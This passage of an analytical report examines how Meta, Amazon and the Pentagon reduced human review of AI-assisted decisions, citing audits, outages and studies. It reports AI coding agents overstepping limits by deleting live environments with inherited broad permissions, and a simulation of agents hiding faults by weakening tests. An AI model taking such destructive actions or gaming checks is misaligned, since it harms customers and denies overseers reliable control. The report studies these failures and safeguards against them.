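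A reasonable argument for using AI is that specialists who spend their days approving minor changes, such as new button colors, have less time to review serious risks, such as a new way of tracking children. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, told NPR that a company wanting both speed and quality will need more AI because "humans can only do so much". She added that people must check such systems.

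Meta described the automated cases as low-risk, but the internal documents show that it was considering automation for AI safety, youth risk and integrity. Some changes in those areas are surely minor, so both accounts could be true. But the FTC order gives products for minors as an example of material risk, which is at least a reason for caution about automating reviews in these areas.

Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, accepted that automation could streamline reviews but warned that quality would suffer if Meta pushed it too far. He said that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and are not judged mainly on privacy. Some past self-assessments, he said, had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". Meta said in a progress update that privacy is a core component of engineers' performance evaluations. That could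 give engineers more reason to prioritize privacy than Krieger suggested, but NPR reported that Meta also judges product teams on how quickly they launch.

A former executive told NPR that launching more products with less scrutiny and opposition meant "creating higher risks". A current employee close to the reviews called the change "fairly irresponsible". Neither gave an example of a harmful product that the new process had approved. Their warnings are informed predictions, and both people may have had a professional stake in human review.

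The change may affect European users less. According to an internal announcement, Meta's European headquarters in Ireland would keep decisions and oversight for products and user data in the European Union. NPR noted that EU law requires large platforms to police themselves more strictly. The announcement does not show whether people in Dublin review every product by hand. If they do review more by hand, any serious risk they find in a feature the AI system had already approved elsewhere would be documented evidence that the system had missed it.

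### How a risk could get through

The AI system bases its decision on what the product team tells it. A team may leave out a use of data because it wants to launch quickly or doesn't see why the use matters. A human reviewer could make the same mistake from the same form, but could also ask a follow-up question. The team then verifies its own compliance, which weakens separation of duties at the end of the process as well as at the start. Meta's progress update describes an automated code check, which would help if it still applies to these projects. The check could confirm that engineers had built a required protection, but not that the system had set the right requirements.

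In *Does Meta Care About User Safety?*, written for the advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center, Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji (2025) argue that AI can only repeat patterns from past assessments. In their view, a model that learned from Meta's earlier approvals would copy the company's tolerance for harm and could not identify unfamiliar dangers.

Current AI models can reason about a feature they have never seen, and Meta has not published how it trained or instructed its system. But Meta has said that it reuses past reviews of similar projects, so it is reasonable to worry that the system will copy old decisions. A feature can closely resemble an approved one and still be dangerous because it reaches children or combines two harmless sources of data. If the system classes it as routine and the team doesn't ask for help, the experts whose time Meta wanted to free will not review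 it.

Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji cite an internal Meta policy that allowed the company's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Legal, policy and engineering staff, including the chief ethicist, had approved it. The example supports their point about learning from bad precedents, but it also shows that human reviewers at Meta could not be relied on to stop a harmful product.

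Wrong approvals are also easy to miss. Product teams have every reason to complain when the system is too strict, but when it is too lenient, they launch on time with a completed review on record. The error may not be discovered until users are harmed, if it is discovered at all.

### What an audit would have to measure

Meta has published no data on how often its AI reviews miss risks or whether outcomes have improved or worsened since the change. The audits it mentioned to NPR could provide that data if they included the right cases.

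Auditors would need to have experts re-review a random sample of automated approvals without seeing the original decisions. They would need to do the same with approvals that people made before 2025. Without that baseline, they couldn't tell whether missing risks in 2 percent of approvals was better or worse than before. They would also need to report serious misses separately, since one feature that exposes children's messages matters more than many badly worded notices.

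Auditors must recheck a large sample of the system's decisions. If Meta automated 90 percent of its 1,400 monthly privacy reviews, the system would decide about 15,000 cases a year. If auditors rechecked 300 of them and found no misses, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 1 percent (the usual rule divides three by the sample size), or about 150 missed risks a year. Auditors should therefore sample more heavily in areas such as youth safety, where a miss would do the most damage.

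Comparing questionnaires with the finished code would show how often teams describe their products inaccurately. Meta could also submit invented projects with hidden risks and count how many the system sends to a person. Its existing privacy "red team", employees who try to get around its safeguards, could design these tests. Counts of privacy incidents after launch would help, but only as a rate per launch, because faster approvals may increase the number of launches.

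Meta has released figures of this kind for content moderation. It said its newer AI systems made 13 percent fewer mistakes than people when acting on violating posts and found 10 percent more actual violations (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Employees quoted in the same article said the systems struggled with nuance and wrongly removed posts. These figures don't cover product reviews, but they show that Meta can compare AI with human reviewers and publish the results.

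### Staff cuts and Meta's 2026 account

In October 2025 Meta cut more than 100 jobs in its risk organization, according to The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025). The article cites reports that executives were frustrated with the team for slowing down product development. It also says that, at that point, AI would review low-risk updates and people would audit them later, while people would still review high or novel risks.

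Protti told staff in a memo that replacing custom manual reviews with a more consistent, automated process had produced "more accurate and reliable compliance outcomes". As a result, Meta no longer needed as many roles in some areas. The passages reporters quoted contain no figures to support the accuracy claim. A spokesperson said the changes reflected the program's maturity and that Meta was maintaining high compliance standards, according to The Hans India's *Meta Replaces Privacy and Risk Teams with AI, Sparking Oversight Concerns*.

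Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* cautions that "automated" need not mean AI, and that Meta had hired heavily in earlier years. A cut of 100 also looks small next to the more than 3,000 employees who Meta has said work mainly on privacy, but Meta has not said how many of them reviewed products or now audit the AI's decisions. If Meta cut those auditors, it weakened the check on its automated reviews while relying on them more.

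Protti (2026) gave a fuller public account the following March in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*. It describes a company-wide program covering privacy, safety and security, with tens of thousands of reviews a year. The AI fills in parts of the forms, identifies legal requirements and scans proposals and code for problems during development. In most cases it does "a first pass", and experts double-check for accuracy and concentrate on the most novel and consequential cases.

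Scanning code can reveal things that a team left off its questionnaire and catch errors that a review of the plan would miss. In a proposal to tighten the 2020 order, the FTC alleged that coding errors in Messenger Kids, an app for children under 13, had let children join group chats and video calls with contacts their parents had not approved. Those errors predate the AI reviews. But when the AI fills in the forms, a busy team may accept a plausible but wrong description of its own product.

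Protti's post doesn't make clear how much the experts check. "Double checking" could mean that a person examines every decision or only a small sample. He also writes that Meta wants manual processes to be "the fallback — not the default", which fits sampling better. He promises "dramatically better outcomes" but gives no error rates or incident counts.

### The outside assessor

The FTC order requires an independent assessor to check such claims. Every two years, the assessor must judge how well Meta's privacy program works and identify its gaps. The assessor may not rely primarily on what management says and must describe the evidence, including any sampling and testing. If Meta changes a safeguard during the period, the assessor must evaluate the new version too. Meta chooses the assessor, but an FTC official and a committee of independent directors must approve the choice. The committee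 also meets with the assessor every quarter, without managers present for part of the meeting.

The first assessment, by the consulting firm Protiviti, covered the six months to April 2021, when people still did most of the reviews. Protiviti found the program "logical and appropriately comprehensive" but wrote that the program's gaps and weaknesses required "substantial additional work", according to MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance*. The public version was heavily redacted, which Meta said was necessary to protect confidential commercial information. *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment* (Protti, 2021) called the report an objective view of the program and the first step in a long process.

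No regulator or assessor has published a finding on the AI reviews, partly because of the order's timetable. If the assessor's two-year periods are counted from April 2021, the one covering most of the AI rollout ends in April 2027, and the assessor then has 60 days to finish the report. The FTC can get information sooner by requesting Meta's quarterly reports, which list every privacy decision.

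Meta disputes the FTC's power to change the order. The FTC has proposed tighter terms but has not finalized them. In November 2026, a lawyer for Meta told a federal judge that the court has exclusive jurisdiction over the settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*. If the judge agrees, the FTC may need the court's approval to require human review or make Meta report how often its AI misses a risk.

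## Amazon's outages and the review of AI-assisted changes

Amazon's engineers used AI tools when changing systems that customers relied on. After outages in December 2025 and March 2026, Amazon and the press disputed how far those tools were to blame. The evidence consists of Amazon's replies and news reports based on internal documents and unnamed employees.

### The cloud cost tool, December 2025

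The December outage hit AWS Cost Explorer, which Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending. According to GeekWire, four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that it lasted 13 hours. They said engineers had let Kiro, an Amazon AI coding agent that can carry out actions itself rather than only suggest text as simpler tools do, make changes. They said it chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

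Amazon blamed "user error", specifically a misconfigured role, and said the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual action. It said the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. The company called AI's involvement a "coincidence", according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

The two accounts are mostly consistent. Amazon said that Kiro asks for authorization by default before acting, but that the employee involved had "broader permissions than expected". Briefly's news digest *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* adds that Kiro normally needs two people's approval to push changes but had its operator's permissions. If so, the agent inherited the employee's excess access, and its changes did not go through the usual approval. AWS had also cited overly broad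 permissions in the Capital One breach.

A role that is tolerable for a careful employee may be too broad for an agent. Amazon is right that a person with the same role as Kiro could have deleted the environment by hand, but a person would probably hesitate before deleting a live system to fix a smaller problem, and Kiro apparently did not.

Amazon could have limited the damage by giving Kiro its own role that let it inspect the live system and propose changes but not delete anything. It could also have required a second person to approve any deletion, even if the operator's role allowed it. Amazon has since introduced "mandatory peer review for production access", meaning access to the systems that customers use. That should catch some overly broad roles. It would help less if a reviewer approves the access but nobody checks what the agent then does with it.

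Employees told the Financial Times that this was at least the second recent disruption involving the company's AI tools. One senior AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon said the claim of a second event affecting AWS was "entirely false", but a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

Alexey Grigorev, an engineer outside Amazon, lost a live system in much the same way. He let Anthropic's Claude Code update a website, and because of a setup error on a new laptop, the agent mistook the live site for duplicates and deleted it, along with years of course data (Nolan, 2026, *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*). Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS. He wrote that by letting the agent both prepare and execute the changes, he had removed the checks that should have prevented the deletion.

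### The retail site, March 2026

Amazon's shopping site had four high-severity incidents in one week in early March, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). The longest, on March 5, kept shoppers from checking out, seeing prices or opening their accounts for about six hours. Amazon attributed that outage to "a software code deployment", according to *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026).

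Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the site's technology, put the outages on the agenda of a weekly operations meeting on March 10. A briefing note for the meeting described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning widespread damage, and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. According to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), the note also listed new uses of AI for which "best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established". The Financial Times saw two versions of the document and reported that someone had deleted the reference to AI before the meeting.

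Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon said its systems let the engineer's error have a "broader impact than it should have". It also said that the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial claims.

Amazon's count may well be accurate, but it doesn't show whether the trend existed, because it covers outages from a single week and the trend in the note reportedly went back to the third quarter of 2025. The two sides also used different categories. A change based on an AI tool's advice is AI-assisted even if an engineer types every line. Amazon's claim that the cause was "unrelated to AI" is harder to accept, because by its own account the AI tool gave the wrong advice.

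Staff may have deleted the reference to correct a hasty draft or to remove an embarrassing finding. Amazon could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing how many serious incidents since mid-2025 followed AI-assisted changes, and what share of all changes were AI-assisted.

In the incident that involved AI, a link to the wiki page and its date might have alerted the engineer that the advice was outdated. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* recommends making agents cite up-to-date sources. A second engineer who knew the system might also have noticed the problem. But people will sometimes act on bad advice, so Amazon also needed a limit on how far one engineer's mistake could spread. Amazon called the other outages separate and unrelated but did not give their causes, so it is unclear which checks would have helped.

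### The disputed sign-off rule

The Financial Times reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer to approve any AI-assisted change. Amazon already had code reviews, but an approval rule specifically for AI output would be new, as The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* pointed out. Amazon denied to Fortune that it required such approval. Wharton's article nevertheless treats the extra senior reviews as fact.

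Internal documents set out a different measure, a 90-day "code safety reset" for roughly 335 "Tier-1" systems, which directly affect ordering, payments and other parts of shopping, according to The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages*. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reported that engineers would have to get two reviews and document their changes before release. The stated aim was to add "controlled friction".

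If those reports are right, Amazon tightened its approvals based on how important the system is, not on whether engineers used AI. Its denial covers only new requirements "for engineers working with AI tools", so Amazon could still have introduced a two-review rule for everyone. A rule based on the system is also easier to enforce than one based on AI use. Anyone can see whether a change touches the payment system, but the engineer who relied on the wiki advice might never have labeled the change as AI-assisted.

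### Layoffs and adoption targets

Amazon cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026. Several engineers told the Financial Times that job cuts had led to more incidents needing a rapid response each day in their units, according to Briefly's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes*. This is plausible, since cuts can remove reviewers and the people who keep a wiki current. But most of the people cut in October were middle managers, and the reports don't compare teams that lost staff with teams that did not.

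Amazon's leaders also set a goal of 80 percent weekly use of AI coding tools and tracked adoption closely, Engadget reported. Such a target could lead engineers to use an agent for work it isn't suited to, but the target isn't evidence that anyone did so in December or March.

Amazon's engineering leaders have since criticized such measures in a memo to the company's developers, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026). The memo calls counts of AI use and code changes "deeply flawed" and warns that treating them as targets could raise costs and complexity, but it also says that these counts correlate well with the results Amazon wants. The memo supports the general worry about targets but does not link them to the outages.

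### When code grows faster than review time

Suppose, using invented figures, that a team submits 100 changes a week and its reviewers have 50 hours to check them. Five of the changes contain a serious fault, and a half-hour review catches 60 percent of such faults. AI then triples the number of changes, while total review time grows by only half. Each change now gets 15 minutes, and a review catches 40 percent of serious faults.

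| | Before AI | With AI, same fault rate | With AI, fewer faults |
|--|--|--|--|
| Changes per week | 100 | 300 | 300 |
| Review time per change | 30 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Changes with a serious fault | 5% | 5% | 3% |
| Faults caught in review | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| Faults released per week | 2 | 9 | 5.4 |
| Faults released per 100 changes | 2 | 3 | 1.8 |

In the last column, AI writes safer code than people did and the failure rate falls slightly, but customers still encounter almost three times as many faults. If the reviewers insisted on half an hour per change, they would finish 150 a week and leave another 150 waiting, which would give managers a strong reason to let some through unread.

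Reviewers may also pay less attention once approvals become routine, just as Uber's test operator did with a car that seldom failed. One Amazon engineer told Nolan that people rely on AI so much that they "stop reviewing the code altogether". *Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Fails* (Hembree, 2026) reports that Amazon's top security engineer has argued that human approval of AI actions stops working when people have to give it repeatedly. These are individual opinions, but studies of other companies have measured the loss of human review.

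### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized business software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI within a year. The company measured output in merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change that colleagues can inspect before it is added to the shared code.

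He and colleagues had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. They compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed. A simple comparison of users with non-users would have been misleading, because early adopters were already more productive than their colleagues. The method works only if both groups' output would have followed the same trend without AI. Their output had moved in parallel before adoption, which supports this assumption but cannot prove it.

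Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. In their main estimate, the researchers attribute a roughly 1.5-fold rise to AI use and the rest to company-wide trends. Total pull requests more than tripled, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold.

The company mostly closed that gap with automated review. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Human reviewers also left written comments on fewer pull requests, 21 percent compared with 39 percent before, and still approved about half without comment. The company's target counted merged pull requests, so it measured the extra output but not the loss of human review.

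The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These results are good evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The AI reviewers may have caught the problems people used to catch, or the human reviews that disappeared may not have been catching many problems.

If the share of changes that fail stays the same while the number of changes grows, failures still increase. Reversals per developer rose about 1.4-fold, while pull requests rose 1.8-fold. He and colleagues also caution that counting reversals misses many defects and outages, as well as code that slowly becomes harder to maintain. Conditions at the company they studied were unusually favorable to AI, with no spending limits on the tools and many new code repositories, so an older retailer's systems might fare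 worse.

### Other evidence on failure rates

Studies of open-source software give mixed results, partly because researchers measure different things. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, looked for later changes that repaired a specific fault in a merged pull request. Within 30 days, 3.7 percent of agents' pull requests needed such a repair, compared with 2.3 percent of people's. Within the same repositories, the odds of needing a repair were 1.62 times as high for agents' work (plausible range 1.10 to 2.39). The agents dated from the first half of 2025, and newer ones may do better.

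*Will It Survive?* (2026) used a different method and reached a more favorable result. It tracked about 649,000 lines of merged code and found that people did not modify agents' lines sooner than human-written ones. However, a line can survive because it works or because nobody has looked at it again, so survival is weaker evidence of quality than a verified repair. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) shows that the conclusion depends on which measure researchers choose.

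*Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) examined 3.52 million changes made inside Google between April 2025 and April 2026. The study found that AI-generated C++ code took more effort to review and used 5 to 8 percent more computing resources, which matters at Google's scale but is a different problem from outages.

Google Cloud (2025) reported that AI adoption was associated with less stable software delivery, and argued that making more changes causes trouble where automated testing is weak and feedback is slow. Its evidence comes largely from a survey, so it cannot show that AI caused the instability. Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* reports a 243 percent rise in incidents per pull request, but Faros sells tools for tracking engineering performance and has a commercial interest in drawing attention to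 the problem.

Human review has declined outside companies too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers open-source AI projects at 224 organizations. People other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the rate for those with such signs was typically about 8 percentage points lower. Weighting the results by contributor eliminated the gap, which suggests that a few prolific contributors accounted for much of it. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), AI tools were the only reviewers for 58 percent of the agent-written pull requests that received any review and 53 percent of the human-written ones, so AI-only review is spreading well beyond AI-written code. Some people may read a change without leaving a record.

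### Which check would help most

Narrower agent permissions best address the kind of failure behind the December outage. They take effort to set up but need no reviewer time for each change, so they remain effective when output triples. Their main weakness is that engineers tend to widen a role's permissions when it blocks their work, and someone then has to notice that the role has changed. They would not have prevented the March change based on wiki advice, because a person with legitimate access made it.

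Automatic tests also keep up with output, but they find only the kinds of faults that someone thought to test for. Agents can weaken these tests. *How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (2026) uses a computer simulation of agents that repair code after a failed test and sometimes hide the fault instead of fixing it. In a simulated team with strong tests, faults reaching customers rose from 0.026 to 0.036 per change. The result depends on how often the simulated agents hide faults, so it shows a possible risk and is not a forecast. A company can reduce that risk by barring the agent that writes a change from editing the tests used to check it.

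Staged rollout can limit the harm from faults that both people and tests miss. If a faulty release had reached only an initial 1 percent of Amazon's shoppers, often called a canary group, the other 99 percent could have kept buying. Amazon has not said whether it staged the March 5 release or, if it did, why the outage lasted six hours. Staging does little to limit the harm from actions that take effect at once, such as deleting a whole environment.

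Senior engineers can notice things that tests miss, such as an outdated assumption about how two systems interact, but their time is scarce. Suppose 200 of the 300 weekly changes in the example came from junior and mid-level engineers using AI. If four senior engineers could each spare five hours a week, they would have six minutes per change. They might end up approving work they barely know, as can happen with a change-approval board, a committee outside the team that approves its releases.

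Senior review is therefore most useful for the few changes that could do serious damage and are hard to undo. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) describes a large, unnamed technology company that used to block all changes during busy periods such as the holidays. The company has moved toward managing changes according to their risk, alongside automated tests, code review and canary releases. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79 percent of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their reviews, but only 25 percent used it to decide which changes deserved the most attention. A company that relies on such rankings, like Meta, risks misrating a dangerous change as routine.

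## The Pentagon's board for waiving requirements on AI

In January 2026, the Pentagon ordered the creation of a board that can waive requirements that slow down its use of AI. Amazon, by contrast, reportedly added reviews for its most important shopping systems after its outages. Because the Pentagon's order is public, its leaders' intentions are clearer than those of leaders at Uber or Capital One.

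### The January 2026 memo

The Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department, issued the order on January 9 in a six-page strategy memo from Secretary Pete Hegseth. Hegseth describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins" and writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memo does not define alignment, a term AI researchers use for how well a system's behavior matches what people want from it.

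The memo creates seven "pace-setting projects". One gives the department's three million staff access to commercial AI models through a website called GenAI.mil, and another develops AI agents to help manage battles. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, the Pentagon's AI office, must measure how quickly each project deploys its systems and report the results monthly. It must also rank other AI projects by speed and impact. Future funding will depend mainly on how much people use a system and how much it helps their missions. The memo does not require error rates or failure counts, so a project that pauses to fix a fault could look slow.

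Hegseth also wants the latest AI models in use within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying them. The department could meet this deadline without skipping checks if vendors let it test models before release, or if it authorized a platform once and treated each new model as an update. Otherwise, it would have to shorten or drop a check.

Under the memo, a "Barrier Removal Board" meets monthly to remove obstacles. The board may "waive non-statutory requirements", meaning those that Congress has not written into law, and pass other obstacles to more senior officials. The memo describes the board in one sentence and sets no test for granting a waiver. It does not require written reasons, an expiry date or publication. White House rules make civilian agencies justify AI waivers in writing. However, *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson,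 2026) reported that the department's AI chief may now waive any requirement in its directive.

The under secretary for research and engineering sets up the board and receives the monthly reports on speed. The same official has supervised the AI office since August 2025, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 audit. That office includes the Responsible AI Division, whose tasks include rigorous testing and monitoring. The under secretary is therefore responsible for fast delivery, oversees the staff who raise safety concerns, and sets up the board that can waive their requirements.

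### What each "blocker" does

Hegseth's list of areas with "blockers" covers data sharing, authorizations to operate, test and evaluation, contracting and hiring. Suppose an Army unit wants a new AI model to predict which trucks will break down. Data-sharing rules determine who may see the maintenance records. The authorization to operate addresses whether the model would give attackers a way into the Army's network. Testing establishes whether the model predicts breakdowns accurately. Contracting review covers the price and whether the Army can keep its repair data if it changes vendors. Hiring rules govern who is hired to run the system.

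The memo does not specify which requirements are statutory. In outline, the division is:

| Area | Mainly fixed by statute | Mainly set by policy or regulation |
|--|--|--|
| Authorization to operate | A duty to protect systems in proportion to risk and test their security regularly | The signed authorization, the evidence behind it and how long it lasts |
| Test and evaluation | Operational and live-fire tests for major weapon programs | Most tests of smaller programs and ordinary software |
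| Contracting | Competition for contracts and limits on spending | Internal reviews and many contract terms |
| Data sharing | Privacy protections for personal records | Approval by the office that holds the data |
| Hiring | Merit-based selection and preference for veterans | Internal approvals and hiring freezes |

The statutory minimum for an office chatbot or planning tool is low. Congress requires the department to secure these systems but lets officials decide most of how to do it, so the board could remove many steps without breaking the law.

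The board cannot waive every non-statutory requirement, because Hegseth does not control all of them. A defense secretary cannot waive an order from the president, and may depart from the government-wide purchasing regulation only as that regulation allows.

Security authorization and performance testing catch different problems. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) cites 2024 Army evaluations in which Maven, a system that finds objects in military imagery, identified them correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. A security review would not have revealed this gap, because a secure system can still misidentify objects. Maven may have improved greatly since then, but there are no newer public figures.

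### The case for moving faster

In a January 2026 speech at SpaceX, Hegseth called barriers to authorization, testing and contracting "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", according to Lopez in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. He argues that delay also endangers soldiers, who may face an enemy with better tools. The Defense Innovation Board (2024), which advises the department, had already identified 13 internal barriers to innovation in areas including security, acquisition and hiring.

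The best support for Hegseth's complaint comes from two critics of his approach: Kane, a former government adviser, and Chaudhry, who works at the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with AI risks. They write that many of the barriers were "long overdue for removal" and that a single authorization can take 12 to 18 months. They also cite a mid-2026 survey of department decision-makers in which none reported a time under six months. They don't say how many people were surveyed, so the result cannot establish a typical time, but it suggests that the problem persisted months after Hegseth's memo.

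Such delays are a problem for AI models because developers update them every few months or even weeks. By the time a reviewer finishes assessing a version, the vendor may have replaced it. Users then either wait for the new version or keep working with an older one. Repeating the same review in several offices adds to the delay. Reciprocity, under which one office accepts another's authorization, is meant to prevent this repetition, but Kane and Chaudhry report that it often still means redoing the whole review.

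This evidence justifies faster authorization, but it doesn't show that delay does more harm than a faulty system would. Hegseth's memo doesn't estimate either harm. The comparison also depends on how the system is used, since a chatbot that makes mistakes on travel forms wastes some time, while a targeting tool that makes mistakes can kill people.

Some projects speed up checks without waiving them. The Army's Project Gatekeeper went live in October 2026 to speed up security approval for vendors' software. Mitchell (2026), in *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models*, reported that the Army will soon use advanced AI models to speed up the testing further. Kane and Chaudhry favor provisional security approval for fast-changing models, with a separate performance test that nobody may relax.

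Practice on GenAI.mil has lagged well behind the 30-day target. The platform opened with Google's Gemini in December 2025, and Hegseth promised in January that xAI's Grok would join "later this month". *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT arrived on August 31. Both had cleared the department's security level for sensitive unclassified data. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's approval followed months of security testing. This indicates that the department did not simply waive security testing to meet Hegseth's date. The delay is only an indirect test of the 30-day target, because a vendor's first product may take longer to approve than a later update, and contract negotiations may have caused some of the delay.

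### Has governance become negotiable?

*Governance as a “Blocker”*, a law article from George Washington University, argues that the memo treats oversight and speed as a zero-sum tradeoff. It contends that Hegseth turned governance from a baseline into "a negotiable exception" by calling authorizations, testing and contracting processes blockers.

The memo's wording only partly supports this reading. Hegseth orders the removal of "blockers to" authorizations and testing, which could mean whatever slows these processes down. His call for quicker reciprocity fits that meaning, because reciprocity still relies on an authorization. But his list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that he also considers the processes themselves obstacles. The board's power to waive requirements is broad enough to cover both meanings.

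Federal officials could already accept risks and waive internal rules before the memo, so the larger change is in how the department makes these decisions. Unlike an authorizing official, who has to weigh risk against benefit, the board exists to remove barriers, and Hegseth told the department to approach risk "as if we were at war". The article's criticism is persuasive here, because the board has no stated test for refusing a waiver and members who want to refuse one have little to rely on.

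The article also objects to the memo's requirement that all the department's contracts for AI services include "any lawful use" language within 180 days. Hegseth's order prevents vendors from imposing stricter limits, which the article argues leaves the government to manage the risk alone. Anthropic had wanted contracts to bar the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and in connection with lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon refused and designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal district judge ruled in August 2026 that the designation was "illegal and baseless", Vincent reported, while a separate challenge continued in an appeals court.

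A reasonable argument for the Pentagon's position is that elected governments, not companies, should decide how a military operates. But if the department removes the vendor's limits, its own checks matter more.

The article is less convincing when it criticizes the memo for making "model objectivity" a main purchasing criterion without giving contracting officers a way to judge it. Hegseth ordered the AI office to develop benchmarks for objectivity within 90 days, so he had at least planned for a method.

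The article's strongest argument is that retirements, buyouts and layoffs are shrinking the workforce that buys and oversees technology, while the memo requires more judgment from those who remain. Air Force Times' *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds* reports that GAO concluded the department had no plan to review the effects of its civilian staff cuts. GAO also found that the department was not prepared to collect lessons from its AI purchases, such as which testing terms to put in contracts, because its policies did not require it to.

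### Cuts to the offices that test

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation heads the independent Pentagon office that oversees tests of whether weapons work under realistic conditions. Hegseth cut the office seven months before the AI memo, using the same distinction between what the law requires and what it does not. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), his order of May 27, eliminated "non-statutory or redundant functions". It limited the office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff and ended contractor support within seven days. Hegseth promised that the changes would save more than $300 million a year.

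Reports of the office's earlier size differ because they count different things. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* gives GAO's figure of 126 authorized civilian positions, and Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) adds that 106 were filled. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reports 82 civilians and 12 military members. By GAO's figures, the order eliminated 76 percent of authorized civilian positions.

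Federal law establishes the office and its duties but sets no minimum number of staff. Hegseth could therefore keep the office, as the law requires, while greatly reducing what it could do.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the office had recovered to 45 civilian positions by January 2026. The number of programs on its oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, but that still left nearly four programs per authorized civilian position, up from about two before the cut. The reorganization did not cause all of the removals. Some programs had finished testing, merged or ended, and the office decided that others no longer needed its oversight.

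The remaining staff told GAO that they had to take on more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. They said this made weapons more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. A halt to one support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months. The office lost senior civilian deputies whose rank had put it "on more equal standing" with the military leaders of weapon programs (GAO, quoted in Office of Senator Warren, 2026). However, GAO also found that the changes streamlined some processes.

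Oversight is thinnest for programs on a faster route called the middle tier of acquisition. Defense News reported that, as of February 2026, the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 such programs, and that its staff worried the military services could use the route to avoid testing required by law. Hegseth has openly accepted some of this risk, saying in November 2025, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." That makes sense if the added risk is of delays or cost overruns, but not if less testing means that soldiers discover the faults in combat.

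The AI office's own reviewers are also short-staffed. Its Responsible AI program had filled three of 10 authorized positions as of February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), which summarizes GAO's October audit, says that the office was unlikely to fill the vacancies during a restructuring and that 29 of the program's 64 planned lines of work were incomplete in April 2026.

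The program's coordinating council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including work on a generative AI toolkit. The lapse began before Hegseth took office and ended before his AI memo, so the memo cannot have caused it. Bot Mutiny reports that GAO recommended creating a charter for the council and addressing the staff shortage, and that the department agreed to both.

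The cuts work against the memo's goal of rapid adoption. GAO notes that the department's 2022 policy presented Responsible AI as a way to speed adoption by building trust. Commanders still need to know whether a system works, even if a waiver can remove the rule requiring a test.

### What Congress and the president changed

Congress put several AI safeguards into the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, and the board cannot waive statutory requirements. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, describe the main ones:

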